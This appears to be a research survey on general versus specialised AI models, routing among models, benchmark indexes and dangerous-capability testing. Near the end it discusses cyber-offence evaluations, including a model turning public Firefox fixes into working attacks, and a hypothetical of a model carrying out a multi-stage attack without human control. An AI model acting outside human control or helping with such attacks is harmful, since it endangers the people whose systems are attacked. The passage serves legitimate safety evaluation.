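The scaffold helped weaker models more. It raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, compared with about three for o3. This suggests that future general models will need it less. But GPT-5, a newer general model, did no better alone than o3 alone and cost slightly more per case. It was also less accurate than o3 with MAI-DxO, assuming that the tests in the two studies were similar enough to compare.

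MAI-DxO's advantage may not have lasted, since the best models are now far ahead of GPT-5. Everyone who wrote the *Science* study works for Microsoft, and nobody else has yet repeated it. The cases included no healthy people, so the study could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a healthy person with a disease.

### Chess engines, protein predictors and tool use

The widest gaps between specialised and general systems involve specialised programs that are not language models. A chess engine such as Stockfish can examine millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer and evaluate them with a small neural network. A language model that chooses moves by reasoning in words can consider only a tiny fraction as many. Even if it eventually played as well, it would need far more computation per move.

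Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. DeepMind trained it on many thousands of shapes that scientists had measured in laboratories, and it outputs a position in space for each atom. A language model could write those positions as numbers, but its usual training does little to improve their accuracy. It may be able to describe in detail what a protein does and still be unable to predict its shape.

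These gaps mostly disappear for the user if the language model can run the specialised program. A model with access to Stockfish can pass it a position, read the reply and explain the move. The engine supplies the chess skill, but the model still has to call it at the right time, describe the position correctly and interpret the answer. If the model describes the position correctly 95% of the time, the pair will play like Stockfish on about 95% of moves and may blunder on the rest.

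Models can also write the program they need. For example, o3 checked its contest answers against a slower program it had written, which it could not have done as reliably by reasoning alone. Writing a program is more flexible than calling an existing tool, but it works best when a short program can solve the problem. No model could quickly write a replacement for AlphaFold, because AlphaFold depends on its training data as well as its code.

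Tool use changes what it means for one model to be best at everything. A language model without tools is unlikely to match both Stockfish at chess and AlphaFold at predicting protein structures. But if every capable model can use the same chess engine, chess hardly affects the choice between them. Anyone comparing systems therefore has to state which tools each one had. The result also depends partly on access, because a model cannot use a program that its user is not allowed to run.

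A specialised model can use a general one in the same way. Microsoft's security system uses a small model for up to 90% of its work and passes the hardest problems to GPT-5.4. Suleyman reports that the system beat Anthropic's Mythos by 12 percentage points on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, at half the cost. Because the system combines a specialised model with a general one, the result is poor evidence that either kind is better by itself.

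### Advanced mathematics

The best evidence for general models comes from mathematics, where they proved major open results in 2026. Researchers have been building specialised programs to prove theorems since the 1950s, so the field had already had decades of specialist work. These proofs show that a model trained for many purposes can do original work at the highest level of one subject.

It is harder to say how general the models were. Some of the proofs came from unreleased models, and outsiders cannot tell how much extra training in mathematics those models received. Even released models have usually been trained on huge numbers of mathematics problems. Such a model may have learned as much about proofs as a specialised model would, and differ only in also being trained on many other subjects.

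The contest between general and specialised models is not clear-cut, because a company can gain a specialised model's advantage by adding the same training to its general model. Epoch AI quotes the writer Steve Newman, who asks how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", meaning in the range of tasks that training covers. If each new skill needs its own training, general models can keep overtaking specialised ones only as long as someone pays for that training.

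### How long a specialist's lead lasts

In programming, specialised systems have tended to lose their lead to the next strong general model. OpenAI's o1-ioi competed in September 2024, and the company published o3's higher score the following February. MAI-Code-1-Flash kept its lead for about two months before cheaper and better general models arrived. In medicine, Med-PaLM 2 kept its lead for less than a year, although the model that beat it was not new.

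A developer can respond to newer general models by specialising again from a better starting point. Microsoft says its Excel model matched GPT-5.4 in June and GPT-5.6 in July. Any single version will soon be out of date, so the advantage depends on how quickly and cheaply the developer can repeat the work. A scaffold is easier to keep current than model weights because it can usually run on a new model with few changes. MAI-DxO, for example, moved from o3 to GPT-5 and improved the results of both models.

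Specialised models keep their advantage longer when cost or speed is tightly limited. A general model that becomes more accurate than a decision model will still cost more if it has to write and reason, and a person waiting for the next line of code will not want to wait for a long chain of thought. The main threat to this advantage is cheap general models, with which MAI-Code-1-Flash competed on price as well as quality.

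The evidence on images and sound shows that specialised models are useful in large products, but not how a general model would have done at the same jobs. Suleyman reports that a Microsoft image model cut computing costs in PowerPoint by up to 84% compared with GPT-Image-2, which is also an image model. The company's speech model cut costs in customer service by up to 89%, and its transcription model halved the error rate in a medical product used in 58 languages.

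GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT in most comparisons, even though BloombergGPT was trained on the archives of a large financial data company, so private data may protect specialists less than is often claimed. A firm can also give its private documents to a general model when it asks a question, without training a new one. A private training environment may be harder to copy than private text. Microsoft trained its Excel model by letting it attempt tasks in the program and rewarding good results, and a rival without the same access to Excel and its users would find it difficult to build an equally realistic environment.

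## Does combining models beat the best single model?

Choosing a model for each request can beat the best single model, but usually by only a few percentage points. Always choosing the best model for the request would often gain 10 to 30 points. Current methods can't achieve most of that gain because they can rarely tell from a request which model will get it right. Choosing by the type of task provides much of the gain they can achieve, and helps most when several models are about equally good overall.

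### Best single model, router and oracle

A router is a program that decides which of several models answers each request. To be worth using for quality alone, it has to beat sending everything to one model. Suppose there are N requests, and let Yᵢₘ be 1 if model m answers request i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The three scores to compare are:

- best single model: B = maxₘ (1/N) Σᵢ Yᵢₘ
- router: R = (1/N) Σᵢ Yᵢ,ᵣ₍ᵢ₎
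- oracle: O = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₘ Yᵢₘ

Here r(i) is the model the router picks for request i. The oracle is an imaginary router that always picks a model that gets the request right, if there is one, so its score is the share of requests that at least one model gets right. B is the highest average result of any single model, while O is the average of the best result on each request. O can therefore never be lower than B, and the oracle gap is the difference between them.

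For example, suppose Model A answers the first three of four requests correctly and Model B answers only the first and the fourth. The best single model scores 75% and the oracle 100%. A router that sends the fourth request to B and the rest to A also scores 100%, but one that does the opposite scores 25%.

### An oracle gap without any specialisation

A large oracle gap can appear even when models have the same strengths. Suppose three models each have a 60% chance of answering any request correctly, independently of one another. All three fail on 0.4³ of requests, or 6.4%, so the oracle scores 93.6%. Yet no model is better than the others at anything, and no router could do better than 60% in the long run. Majority voting on yes-or-no questions would raise the score only to 64.8%.

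Asking one such model three times would give the same 93.6%, so an oracle looks even better when it can also pick among repeated answers. Across 21 models and 16 benchmarks, perfect selection among models would cut errors by 54% compared with each benchmark's best model at the same cost. Also selecting perfectly among repeated answers would cut them by 82%. Because both figures assume perfect selection, they measure how often the pool contains a right answer, which is more often than a user could count on getting one.

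### What real routers gain

One simple routing method, called nearest neighbours, turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds past requests with similar numbers, and picks the model that did best on those. More elaborate routers use a neural network trained to predict each model's chance of success.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 datasets. They ran two separate experiments, one with small models of roughly 7 to 9 billion weights and one with the flagship models of 2025. The scores are average percentages of correct answers:

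| Models | Best single model | Best router | Best model for each dataset | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 small models, 15 datasets | 68.0 | 71.9 | 73.1 | 91.6 |
| 13 flagship models, 10 datasets | 66.0 | 68.6 | 69.2 | 85.7 |

The best router gained 3.9 points with the small models (17% of the oracle gap) and 2.6 points with the flagships (13%). Several other routers, including a commercial one, did worse than the best single model. The leading routers for small models came close to the score from using the best model for each dataset. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that routers mostly recognise broad kinds of task, such as mathematics or code, and learn little about individual requests.

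The flagship result also depends heavily on one dataset, SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. GPT-5, the best single model, led on seven of the ten datasets but scored only 17% on SWE-Bench, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35%. GPT-5's low score may reflect how the researchers ran the benchmark, since GPT-5.2 scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified in Epoch AI's tests a few months later. On the other nine datasets, Avengers-Pro, the best router overall, beat GPT-5 by 0.9 points, and RouteLLM, another router, beat GPT-5 by 1.9.

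Routing helped more with cost than with accuracy. The best router could match GPT-5's accuracy for 32% less money by sending easier requests to cheaper models. Routers may therefore be more useful to customers who are happy with the best model's quality than to those who want higher quality.

### Why different routers reach the same level

In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. On average, only 0.22 points separated the top five methods, and the nearest-neighbours method was at or near the top on every benchmark. Even the best routers scored 11 to 29 points below the oracle.

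Most of the shortfall came from requests that few models could answer. On one benchmark with nine models, requests that three or fewer models answered correctly made up 14% of all requests but 65% of the shortfall. The routers kept picking the models that were strongest overall, although the correct answers to these hard requests were spread much more evenly across the models.

Li and colleagues found the same weakness in routers choosing among 20 small models. On requests that at most three of the models could answer, two of the leading routers picked a model that answered correctly in about 24% of cases. Random picks would have been right in at most 15%, so the routers had learned only a little about which model to choose.

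Routers with the same score can choose different models. Some pairs of leading routers disagreed on up to 70% of requests, yet their accuracy typically differed by about half a point or less. Each solved requests that the other missed, in nearly equal numbers.

Lu and colleagues then tried to improve eight of the routers by giving them 13 times as much training data, using a larger network to read the requests, and training that network specifically for routing. Together these changes raised accuracy by 1.24 points on average, leaving the routers about 13 points below the oracle. The researchers suggest that a router may need information beyond the request, such as the beginning of each model's attempt. That would take more computation, because several models would have to start work on every request.

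### How much of the gap is luck?

To check whether lucky answers had inflated the oracle's score, Lu and colleagues ran each of nine models ten times on 5,000 questions. They counted a model as right on a question only if most of its ten answers were right. The oracle's score fell only slightly, from 82.7% to 81.7%.

This is good evidence that the gap does not come mainly from models getting lucky on questions they usually get wrong. A model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly would be right in at least six of ten attempts less than 5% of the time. But the check can't rule out luck when the chances are higher. For the three equal models described earlier, the oracle would score about 95% by majority, slightly more than on single answers, although a router would still have nothing to learn. The researchers also compared the oracle's majority score with the best router's old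 score, without rescoring the router by majority.

Repeating the run is more informative here. With the three equal models, 48% of results would change between runs. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, asked 14 models the same 294 questions twice, with the randomness setting at its minimum. Only 5.4% of the results changed, so most differences between these models were repeatable.

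A difference between models can be repeatable and still be impossible to predict. A model might fail one question every time because of an incidental detail of its wording, yet succeed on another that looks just like it. An oracle would benefit from this difference, but a router could do so only if it had learned which wordings cause failures.

Overlap figures can easily mislead, as shown by results from KWBench, a benchmark of professional tasks in fields such as finance and strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61 of its 223 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 47, but only 26 tasks were passed by both. The top eight models together passed 113 tasks, 44 of which only one model passed. KWBench's *Models Solve Different Tasks* argues that the models have distinct areas of expertise, and that random scoring errors would have produced a high overlap.

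Random errors would reduce the overlap. A model with a 50% chance of passing each of 108 tasks, and no chance on the rest, would pass about 54 in each run. Two runs would share about 27 of the 81 tasks passed in at least one of them, or one-third, which is almost the same as the 26 out of 82 for Claude and GPT. The two models may well have different expertise, but KWBench reports no repeat runs, so its figures can't separate expertise from luck.

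### Two estimates of how much depends on the type of task

The oracle gap combines the gain from using the best model for each type of task with the further gain from choosing the best model for each individual task within a type. The first gain is much easier to obtain because it needs only a fixed table that matches each type of task to a model.

Lee's August 2026 study suggests that choosing a model by task type can close most of the gap between the best single model and an oracle that picks the best model for each question. The study's 294 questions cover seven task types in Korean, English and Hindi. On the first run, the best single model answered 249 correctly and the oracle 280, a gap of 31. Using the best model for each task type raised the score to 268, closing 19 of the 31. In Li and colleagues' results, choosing by dataset closes only about a fifth of the gap.

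The two studies divide the work in much the same way, since Lee takes each task type from a single source. Converting both to percentage points shows where they differ:

| Models | Gain from choosing by type or dataset | Further gain to the oracle | Share of gap closed by type or dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, small | 5.1 | 18.5 | 22% |
| Li and colleagues, flagship | 3.2 | 16.5 | 16% |
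| Lee, first run | 6.5 | 4.1 | 61% |

The gains from choosing by type are fairly similar. Most of the disagreement comes from the further gain, which is about four times as large in Li and colleagues' results.

One likely reason is that their datasets leave more room for lucky guesses. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the best small model scored 59% and the oracle 97%. These questions have four options, so if 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time. On a test of recognising emotions in dialogue, the best model scored 56% and the oracle 88%. Five of Lee's seven task types, including arithmetic and coding, are hard to get right by guessing. Lee's best single model also answered 85% of the questions correctly, so there was less room for improvement.

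Lee's gain of 19 questions is probably an overestimate too. Both studies chose the best model for each group after seeing the scores, then measured the gain on the same questions. This inflates the gain more when groups are small, and Lee's task types have only 42 questions each. If 14 equally good models each had an independent 80% chance on every question, choosing the best one for each task type would appear, by luck alone, to gain about 17 questions over the best single model. Real models tend to miss the same hard questions, which makes the effect smaller, but Lee's gain would probably still shrink on new questions.

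Neither 61% nor 20% is therefore a reliable general estimate. The gain in points is a better guide. In these experiments it was between three and seven points, without adjusting for choices made in hindsight.

Lee also scored the models more strictly, counting an answer as correct only if the model was right in both runs. Choosing a model by task type then gained 21 of the 29 questions that routing could add, and choosing by language as well gained two more. A more sophisticated router could have gained only the remaining six, so Lee decided not to build one.

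Lee adopted a fixed table instead, with one model for each combination of task type and language and some preference for cheaper models. It answered 262 questions correctly in both runs at $3.33 per run, compared with 245 at $7.69 for Claude Opus 5. This comparison also used the questions the table was built from. The saving is large enough that it would probably hold on new questions, but the lead in accuracy might not.

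### What can be certified

Picking the best of several models or routers after seeing their scores tends to exaggerate how good the winner is, and ordinary confidence intervals ignore this. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, calculate intervals that allow for it. They separate three quantities:

1. the oracle gap;
2. the gain of the best possible router that sees only the request;
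3. the gain of the best router that someone has actually built and tested.

Choosing the best model for each request with hindsight gives the largest gain a router could have over the best single model. The best possible router that sees only the request can't gain more than that, and an actual router can't gain more than the best possible one. The best possible router's gain is usually unknown. If a router fails, that shows only that its method didn't work, since the request might contain clues that a better method could use.

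To find a safe lower limit for the oracle gap, the researchers calculate one interval for the oracle's score and another for every model's. They then subtract the highest upper limit of any model from the oracle's lower limit. This works whichever model turns out to be best. The table shows their results for eight small models, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Oracle gap | 95% interval for the gap | Gain of best router |
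|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 9.7 | 1.6 to 18.1 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 28.0 | 16.2 to 39.3 | 2.6 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 20.0 | 4.1 to 35.6 | 1.5 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 30.7 | 18.1 to 42.6 | 2.3 |

All the lower limits are above zero, so the oracle gap is real on every benchmark. But the three equal models described earlier would pass the same test, so the result doesn't show that these models are specialised.

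The gains from routing are much less certain. Each benchmark had 200 or 300 questions, and the gain on each was between three and eight questions. Shihab and colleagues calculated an interval for the gain from the best of 11 strategies, which included their strongest router and each model used alone. The interval began at zero on every benchmark and had an upper limit between 12 and 21 points, so the data are compatible with routing being useless or very useful. A developer would need a much larger test to certify a gain of two points.

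### When one model is far ahead

Most of these experiments used small or old models. Shihab and colleagues used models with at most 7 billion weights. RouterBench, one of the five benchmarks in Lu and colleagues' study, uses models from the era of GPT-4 and Claude 2. Their own benchmark uses nine inexpensive models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Small models from different developers may differ from each other more than flagship models do, so these experiments may overstate how useful it is to combine frontier models.

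Lee's pool is the most relevant to late 2026 because it includes Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models that summer, but none of them was far ahead. Under the stricter scoring rule, Opus 5 beat the much cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash by a single question, and five different models came first depending on the scoring rule and the language. Routing can help most when models are this closely matched.

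Routing is harder when one model is much better overall. Suppose Model A answers 90% of requests correctly and Model B answers 60%. If only B is right on 3% of all requests, then only A is right on 33%. Sending requests to B at random would lose 11 right answers for every one gained, so the router should choose B only when there is strong evidence that B will do better on that request. If both models scored 75% and each was the only one right on 15% of requests, even weak evidence about which to use would help.

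The closest real example is GPT-5 in the flagship experiment. It led the next model by five points, and routing still gained 2.6 points, though much of that gain came from GPT-5's strange result on SWE-Bench. A model's overall lead matters less if it has an obvious weak domain, because a router can send tasks in that domain to another model.

None of the pools includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. These two are close overall but seem to have different strengths, so choosing between them by type of task should work somewhat better than using either alone. Adding a third model well behind both would probably help much less, unless it has a clear speciality. Li and colleagues also found that extra models bring diminishing returns, and that even an oracle can do better with a few well-chosen models than with a larger random set.

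### Asking several models at once

A system can also send the same question to several models and choose among their answers. Combining two strong models helps little if they fail on the same requests, so the best models to combine are not always the highest-scoring ones.

*FlexRouter*, by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), applies this idea to a pool of 3,811 models. For each request, it selects up to ten that are likely to succeed and unlikely to fail together. Across five benchmarks, at least one of the selected models was right 86% of the time on average, compared with 62% for a strong single model such as GPT-4.

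But someone or something still has to pick the right answer from the ten. Wei and colleagues say their figure measures coverage and should not be read as final accuracy. It has the same limitation as an oracle score, but draws on fewer models.

Shihab and colleagues tested several ways of choosing among the models' answers, including a vote and a separate checker that read them. The checker did best on ARC-Challenge, where it scored 89.3%, compared with 87.3% for the best single model and 97.0% for the oracle. It was less successful on the other benchmarks. Choosing is much easier when a program can test the answers, as in programming contests, so asking several models is more promising there than in work that depends on judgement.

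### Four agents with scattered evidence

Combining models can also mean having them discuss a problem. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested this in 2026 with an experiment that psychologists have long used on people. Four AI agents had to reach a decision together. The evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them knew the facts that pointed to the right one. For the group to choose correctly, whoever knew those facts had to press their case, and the others had to trust them over the apparent consensus.

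With most model families, the group chose correctly in only 17–36% of runs. The exception was Anthropic's Mythos 5, whose groups chose correctly in about 85% of runs, for reasons that Azhar and Warren say are unknown. A single agent that held all the evidence was right nearly every time.

The single agent had an easier task, since it didn't need to learn anything from other agents. The experiment shows that splitting evidence between agents can hurt performance, and that a developer should give one agent all the evidence where possible. Developers can't always do this, for example when the evidence is too long for one model to read or belongs to different companies. Mythos 5's high score also suggests that group discussion doesn't inherently cause the problem.

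The results are grouped by model family, which suggests each group consisted of similar models. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a mixed team of Claude and GPT models would do better than either alone. A mixed team might produce more varied ideas, but it would still have to identify the good ones. In an earlier test by Azhar and Warren, with Rohit Krishnan, blending several models' answers kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that came from a single model.

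## What uneven capability changes in evaluation

When models have different strengths, the choice of tests can determine which one ranks first. Two widely used indexes had different leaders in September 2026, and on one of them the order reversed within two months although neither model had changed. Evaluators now publish more scores by domain, keep more of their questions private and report uncertainty, but each of these practices has a drawback. Overall scores are an especially poor guide to safety, because a model can be dangerous in one field without being the best on average.

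### The same two models in three different orders

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, five points below Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Lee reported the opposite order, with Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. Artificial Analysis then revised its index several times, and Fable's lead disappeared:

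| Version of the Artificial Analysis index | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (early September) | 66 | 61 |
| 4.3 (September) | 53 | 53 |
| 5.0 (late October) | 50 | 57 |

Fable's score fell because the newer tests were harder for it, not because the model got worse. On the old version of Terminal-Bench, in which models work through a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 91.4%, narrowly the best result Artificial Analysis (2026) had seen. On the harder version in index 4.3, Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 52.0%. The test counts for 10% of the index, so Astra's lead was worth 0.7 index points. Artificial Analysis had also just added GDP.pdf, the benchmark of questions about professional documents, at a weight of 10%. Astra led there by 33.2% to 26.2%, worth another 0.7 points.

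For version 5 of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed two tests on which Fable had done better, SciCode (scientific programming) and GDPval-AA (office work). It gave 30% of the index to two new tests, FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) and Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research). Not every change helped Astra. Artificial Analysis cut the weight of GDP.pdf to 5% and kept AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects on which Fable was ahead, at 15%.

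The revisions also changed other comparisons. On 3 September, Astra was level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A day later, after Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2, Astra led Sol by four points.

The disagreement with Epoch's index probably has a similar cause. Epoch's index includes FrontierMath and other mathematics benchmarks, and mathematics is Astra's strongest domain. Artificial Analysis had dropped its last separate mathematics test in January. Chance may also have contributed, since Astra's two-point lead on Epoch's index was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

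Scores can change even when most questions stay the same. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the AI models that grade some answers. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

A model's effort setting, which controls how long it reasons, often matters more than which company made it. On version 5, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores from 43 at the lowest setting to 57 at the highest. The reversal does not depend on the effort setting, though, because Astra scored 52 at medium effort, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists no score above 50 for Fable 5.1 at any setting.

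### How weights decide the winner

The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average. The gap between two models, F and G, is therefore the weighted sum of their gaps in each category:

gap = Σ wₖ(Fₖ − Gₖ)

Here wₖ is the weight of category k, and Fₖ and Gₖ are the two models' scores in it. Artificial Analysis gave its "agents" category, mostly office work, a weight of 34% in version 4.1, and 25% in version 5 under the name "knowledge work". Both weights are reasonable. The table applies the two sets of weights to the same invented scores:

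| Category | Model F | Model G | Version 4.1 weight | Version 5 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70 | 55 | 34% | 25% |
| Coding | 55 | 60 | 24% | 25% |
| Science | 50 | 55 | 24% | 25% |
| General | 50 | 59 | 18% | 25% |
| **Index with version 4.1 weights** | **58.0** | **56.9** | | |
| **Index with version 5 weights** | **56.3** | **57.3** | | |

Model F wins with the first set of weights and Model G with the second. If the other three categories share the remaining weight equally, F wins whenever office work counts for more than about 30%. The right weight depends on what the reader wants the model to do, so no statistical test can settle whether 25% or 34% is correct.

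How much a test counts in the index depends on how its results are scaled as well as on its official weight. AA-Briefcase results are Elo ratings, as in chess. Artificial Analysis converts them for the index by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 Elo points becomes five percentage points on the test and, at a weight of 15%, 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect of that lead without changing the official weight.

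Easy tests lose influence in the same way. If all the leading models score between 90% and 92% on a test with a weight of 10%, that test can change the gap between any two of them by at most 0.2 index points.

### The case for composite scores

An index fixed in advance by an outsider makes it harder for a developer to select flattering results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces the model as the world's most intelligent and reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Artificial Analysis found that the model scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Humanity's Last Exam but about 80 Elo points lower on GDPval-AA. Astra was also two or three points worse at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. A composite score counts these losses along with the gains.

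Composite scores also predict most other scores fairly well, although they separate strong models from weak ones much more reliably than they rank the top two. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models when version 5 appeared, and no reasonable change of weights would put a model that scores 20 at the top.

Supporters also value composites for being stable and comparable over time. This is a fair description of the ECI, because its difficulty estimates let Epoch add harder benchmarks without starting a new scale. It is less true of the main Artificial Analysis index. The company held back updates to keep the index stable during several major launches, but then revised it three times in two months to keep up with the models.

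Fable 5.1's score fell from 66 to 50 between versions of the index, so scores from different versions are not comparable. Artificial Analysis has since launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks models on one continuous scale.

The company accepts that its main index may not suit every use, but is confident that no other metric gives a more useful overall comparison. Even if that is true, the index may not show which of two close rivals is better. A simple weighted average also can't be updated to stay relevant while keeping old and new scores comparable.

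### Scores by domain

One alternative is to publish a separate index for each domain. Artificial Analysis publishes six, for finance, business strategy, law, medicine, engineering and economics. The testing can be less specialised than the names suggest. The finance and legal indexes draw on the same five benchmarks, so a model's scores on the two can differ only because the indexes weight the benchmarks differently or count different questions from them.

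Domain indexes also use less data. Epoch AI requires only two benchmark results for a score in mathematics or software engineering, compared with four for the general ECI, so one odd result has much more influence on a domain score.

With a capability profile, no one has to choose weights. Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of language model designs shows each model's scores in the four categories of the Artificial Analysis index beside its total. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, but scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in the general category, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. The total alone doesn't show that its highest category score is about three times its lowest.

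Science isn't necessarily Mistral's weakest subject, though, because the science tests may be harder for every model.

Profiles are also often incomplete. In early November, only 17 of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery had a score in any category of the new index.

Two models can have nearly the same overall score on a benchmark but different strengths. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.1 scored 1,694 points and Claude Opus 5 scored 1,685. Fable scored higher on analysis (2,025 to 1,980) but lower on presentation (1,495 to 1,572).

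Morris and colleagues suggest that developers include profiles in a model's published documentation. They also propose comparing the profile with the strengths and weaknesses that users notice. A large difference could mean that people struggle to use the model well, or that the benchmarks don't resemble their work. Morris and colleagues admit that profiles might confuse ordinary users, so someone would have to test whether profiles help people make better decisions.

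### Private tests, repeated runs and intervals

A model that has seen a test's answers during training can appear to have a strength that it doesn't show on new questions. To prevent this, evaluators keep some questions or answers private. Tests with private questions or answers made up 40% of the Artificial Analysis index in version 4.2, twice the earlier share, and 60% in version 5.

Independent researchers can find and report mistakes in a public test, but outsiders have to trust the organisation that wrote a private one. A company can also write tests based on its own work, as Epoch did, but it has to pay people to prepare the tasks and judge the answers.

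Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times and each of the 100 tasks in GDP.pdf five times. It asks each of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, only once, since luck matters less in a larger test.

However, repeating a task does not show how the model would do on different tasks. Suppose a model always solves 59% of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks and never solves the rest. If the tasks are a random sample of similar work, the standard error of its score is about six points, whether the evaluator runs each task once or a hundred times. Only adding tasks would reduce it. Astra's seven-point lead over Fable on this test is therefore weak evidence on its own.

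More testing soon becomes expensive. Astra generated 54.3 million tokens on version 5 of the index at its highest effort setting, which would cost about $2,700 at its list price of $50 per million. Fable 5.1 generated 110 million tokens, which would cost about $5,500 at the same price. These estimates exclude input tokens, and tripling the number of runs would roughly triple the cost.

Confidence intervals are easy to calculate once the results exist, but reporting them can leave an evaluator without a clear winner. For example, Fable 5.1 led Opus 5 on GDPval-AA by 1,853 points to 1,824, but their intervals overlapped, so the data don't firmly establish which model is better.

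### Testing for dangerous capabilities

AI companies' safety frameworks set out which dangers the companies will test for and what precautions they will take if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Morris and colleagues note that companies use these frameworks to look for peaks in particular capabilities, such as helping someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems.

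An average score can hide a model's strength in one subject. Suppose a company decides that a model needs extra safeguards if it scores 60 or more on a cybersecurity test. A model that scores 65 in cybersecurity needs the safeguards even if it averages 45 across all subjects, while a model that scores 55 in every subject does not.

The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 shows that a model can do harm without a leading average score. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that it scored 32 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, 26 points below the leader. Yet Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that it could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so an attacker could study them to find the flaws in the version people were still running.

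This does not show that GLM-5.3 is unusually good at cybersecurity for a model of its general ability. A model can pass a danger threshold because it is unusually strong in one domain or because all its abilities have improved. Safety testers need to measure the dangerous ability directly in either case.

### The floor and the peaks

Morris and colleagues propose tracking both a model's general floor, the level of ability it has across tasks, and its peaks in dangerous skills. They expect dangerous peaks to become more likely as the floor rises, partly because specialised skills are easier to build on a strong general base. But tracking only the floor could miss a sudden improvement in one dangerous skill.

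There are two opposed hypotheses about whether uneven models are riskier than even ones. One is that an uneven model is more dangerous because it may have superhuman ability in a narrow field but lack the common sense to use it safely. It could cause an accident by pursuing a goal without foreseeing the consequences, or help someone do deliberate harm. The other is that an uneven model is less dangerous because it can't carry out a complex plan alone. It would still need people to do the parts it is bad at, which gives them a chance to stop it.

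Both hypotheses could be true of different risks. Suppose an attack has four stages, all of which must succeed, and the chances of success at each stage are independent. An uneven model has a 90% chance at three stages and 10% at the fourth, while an even model has a 70% chance at all four. Both average 70%. Now suppose that a skilled person can take over one stage and always succeeds at it:

| Model | Chance of success alone | With a person doing the weakest stage |
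|---|---|---|
| Uneven (90%, 90%, 90%, 10%) | 7% | 73% |
| Even (70% at every stage) | 24% | 34% |

The even model is more dangerous if it acts alone, but the uneven one is more dangerous when used by someone who can make up for its weakness. A company worried about criminals should therefore pay close attention to a model's strongest skills. If the company is mainly worried about a model acting without human control, the weakest necessary skill may matter more.

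The example also shows why improvement in a model's weakest stage is a warning sign. If the uneven model's weakest stage improved from 10% to 50%, its chance of succeeding alone would rise about fivefold, from 7% to 36%, even though its strongest stages had not improved. Its profile would also become more even, so a falling jaggedness index is not evidence that a model is becoming safer.

These numbers are invented, and Morris and colleagues offer no data that would settle the question. They call for research into how measures of unevenness relate to actual harm. Until that research exists, evaluators have good reason to report both a model's weakest and strongest capabilities, but not to treat unevenness as a measure of risk.

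### Epoch's cybersecurity index

The general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so it is poorly suited to detecting unusual strength in cybersecurity. Epoch AI therefore added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the existing set and re-estimated the difficulty and slope of every benchmark. It then calculated each model's Cyber ECI from that model's cybersecurity results alone.

Some models have a Cyber ECI but no general one. An early preview of Claude Mythos, for instance, had enough cybersecurity results for a Cyber ECI but too few general benchmark results for a general one. Calculating the Cyber ECI separately has drawbacks. It may lag behind updates to the general index, and its uncertainty intervals come from 2,000 repeated calculations instead of the usual 10,000.

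The Cyber ECI compares models with one another, so it can show which models are ahead and how quickly others are catching up, but not, by itself, whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. A company that wants to know whether its model could break into a hospital's network has to test it on something similar and allow for refusals.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

A model's lag is usually the time since the best closed models had the same score. Estimates for open-weight models vary with the domain and the method:

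| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis scores (Raschka) | About 3 months | December 2026 |
| General ECI (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average | May 2026 |
| Cyber ECI (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Furniture assembly from photographs (Epoch AI) | About 7 months | September 2026 |

Raschka's estimate of the general lag, from his article *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, is not directly comparable with Epoch's estimate for cybersecurity, which is twice as long. Raschka's is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released the weights when version 5 of the index came out in late October. Epoch's is for the older GLM-5.3. Part of the difference may therefore reflect the arrival of a better open-weight model.

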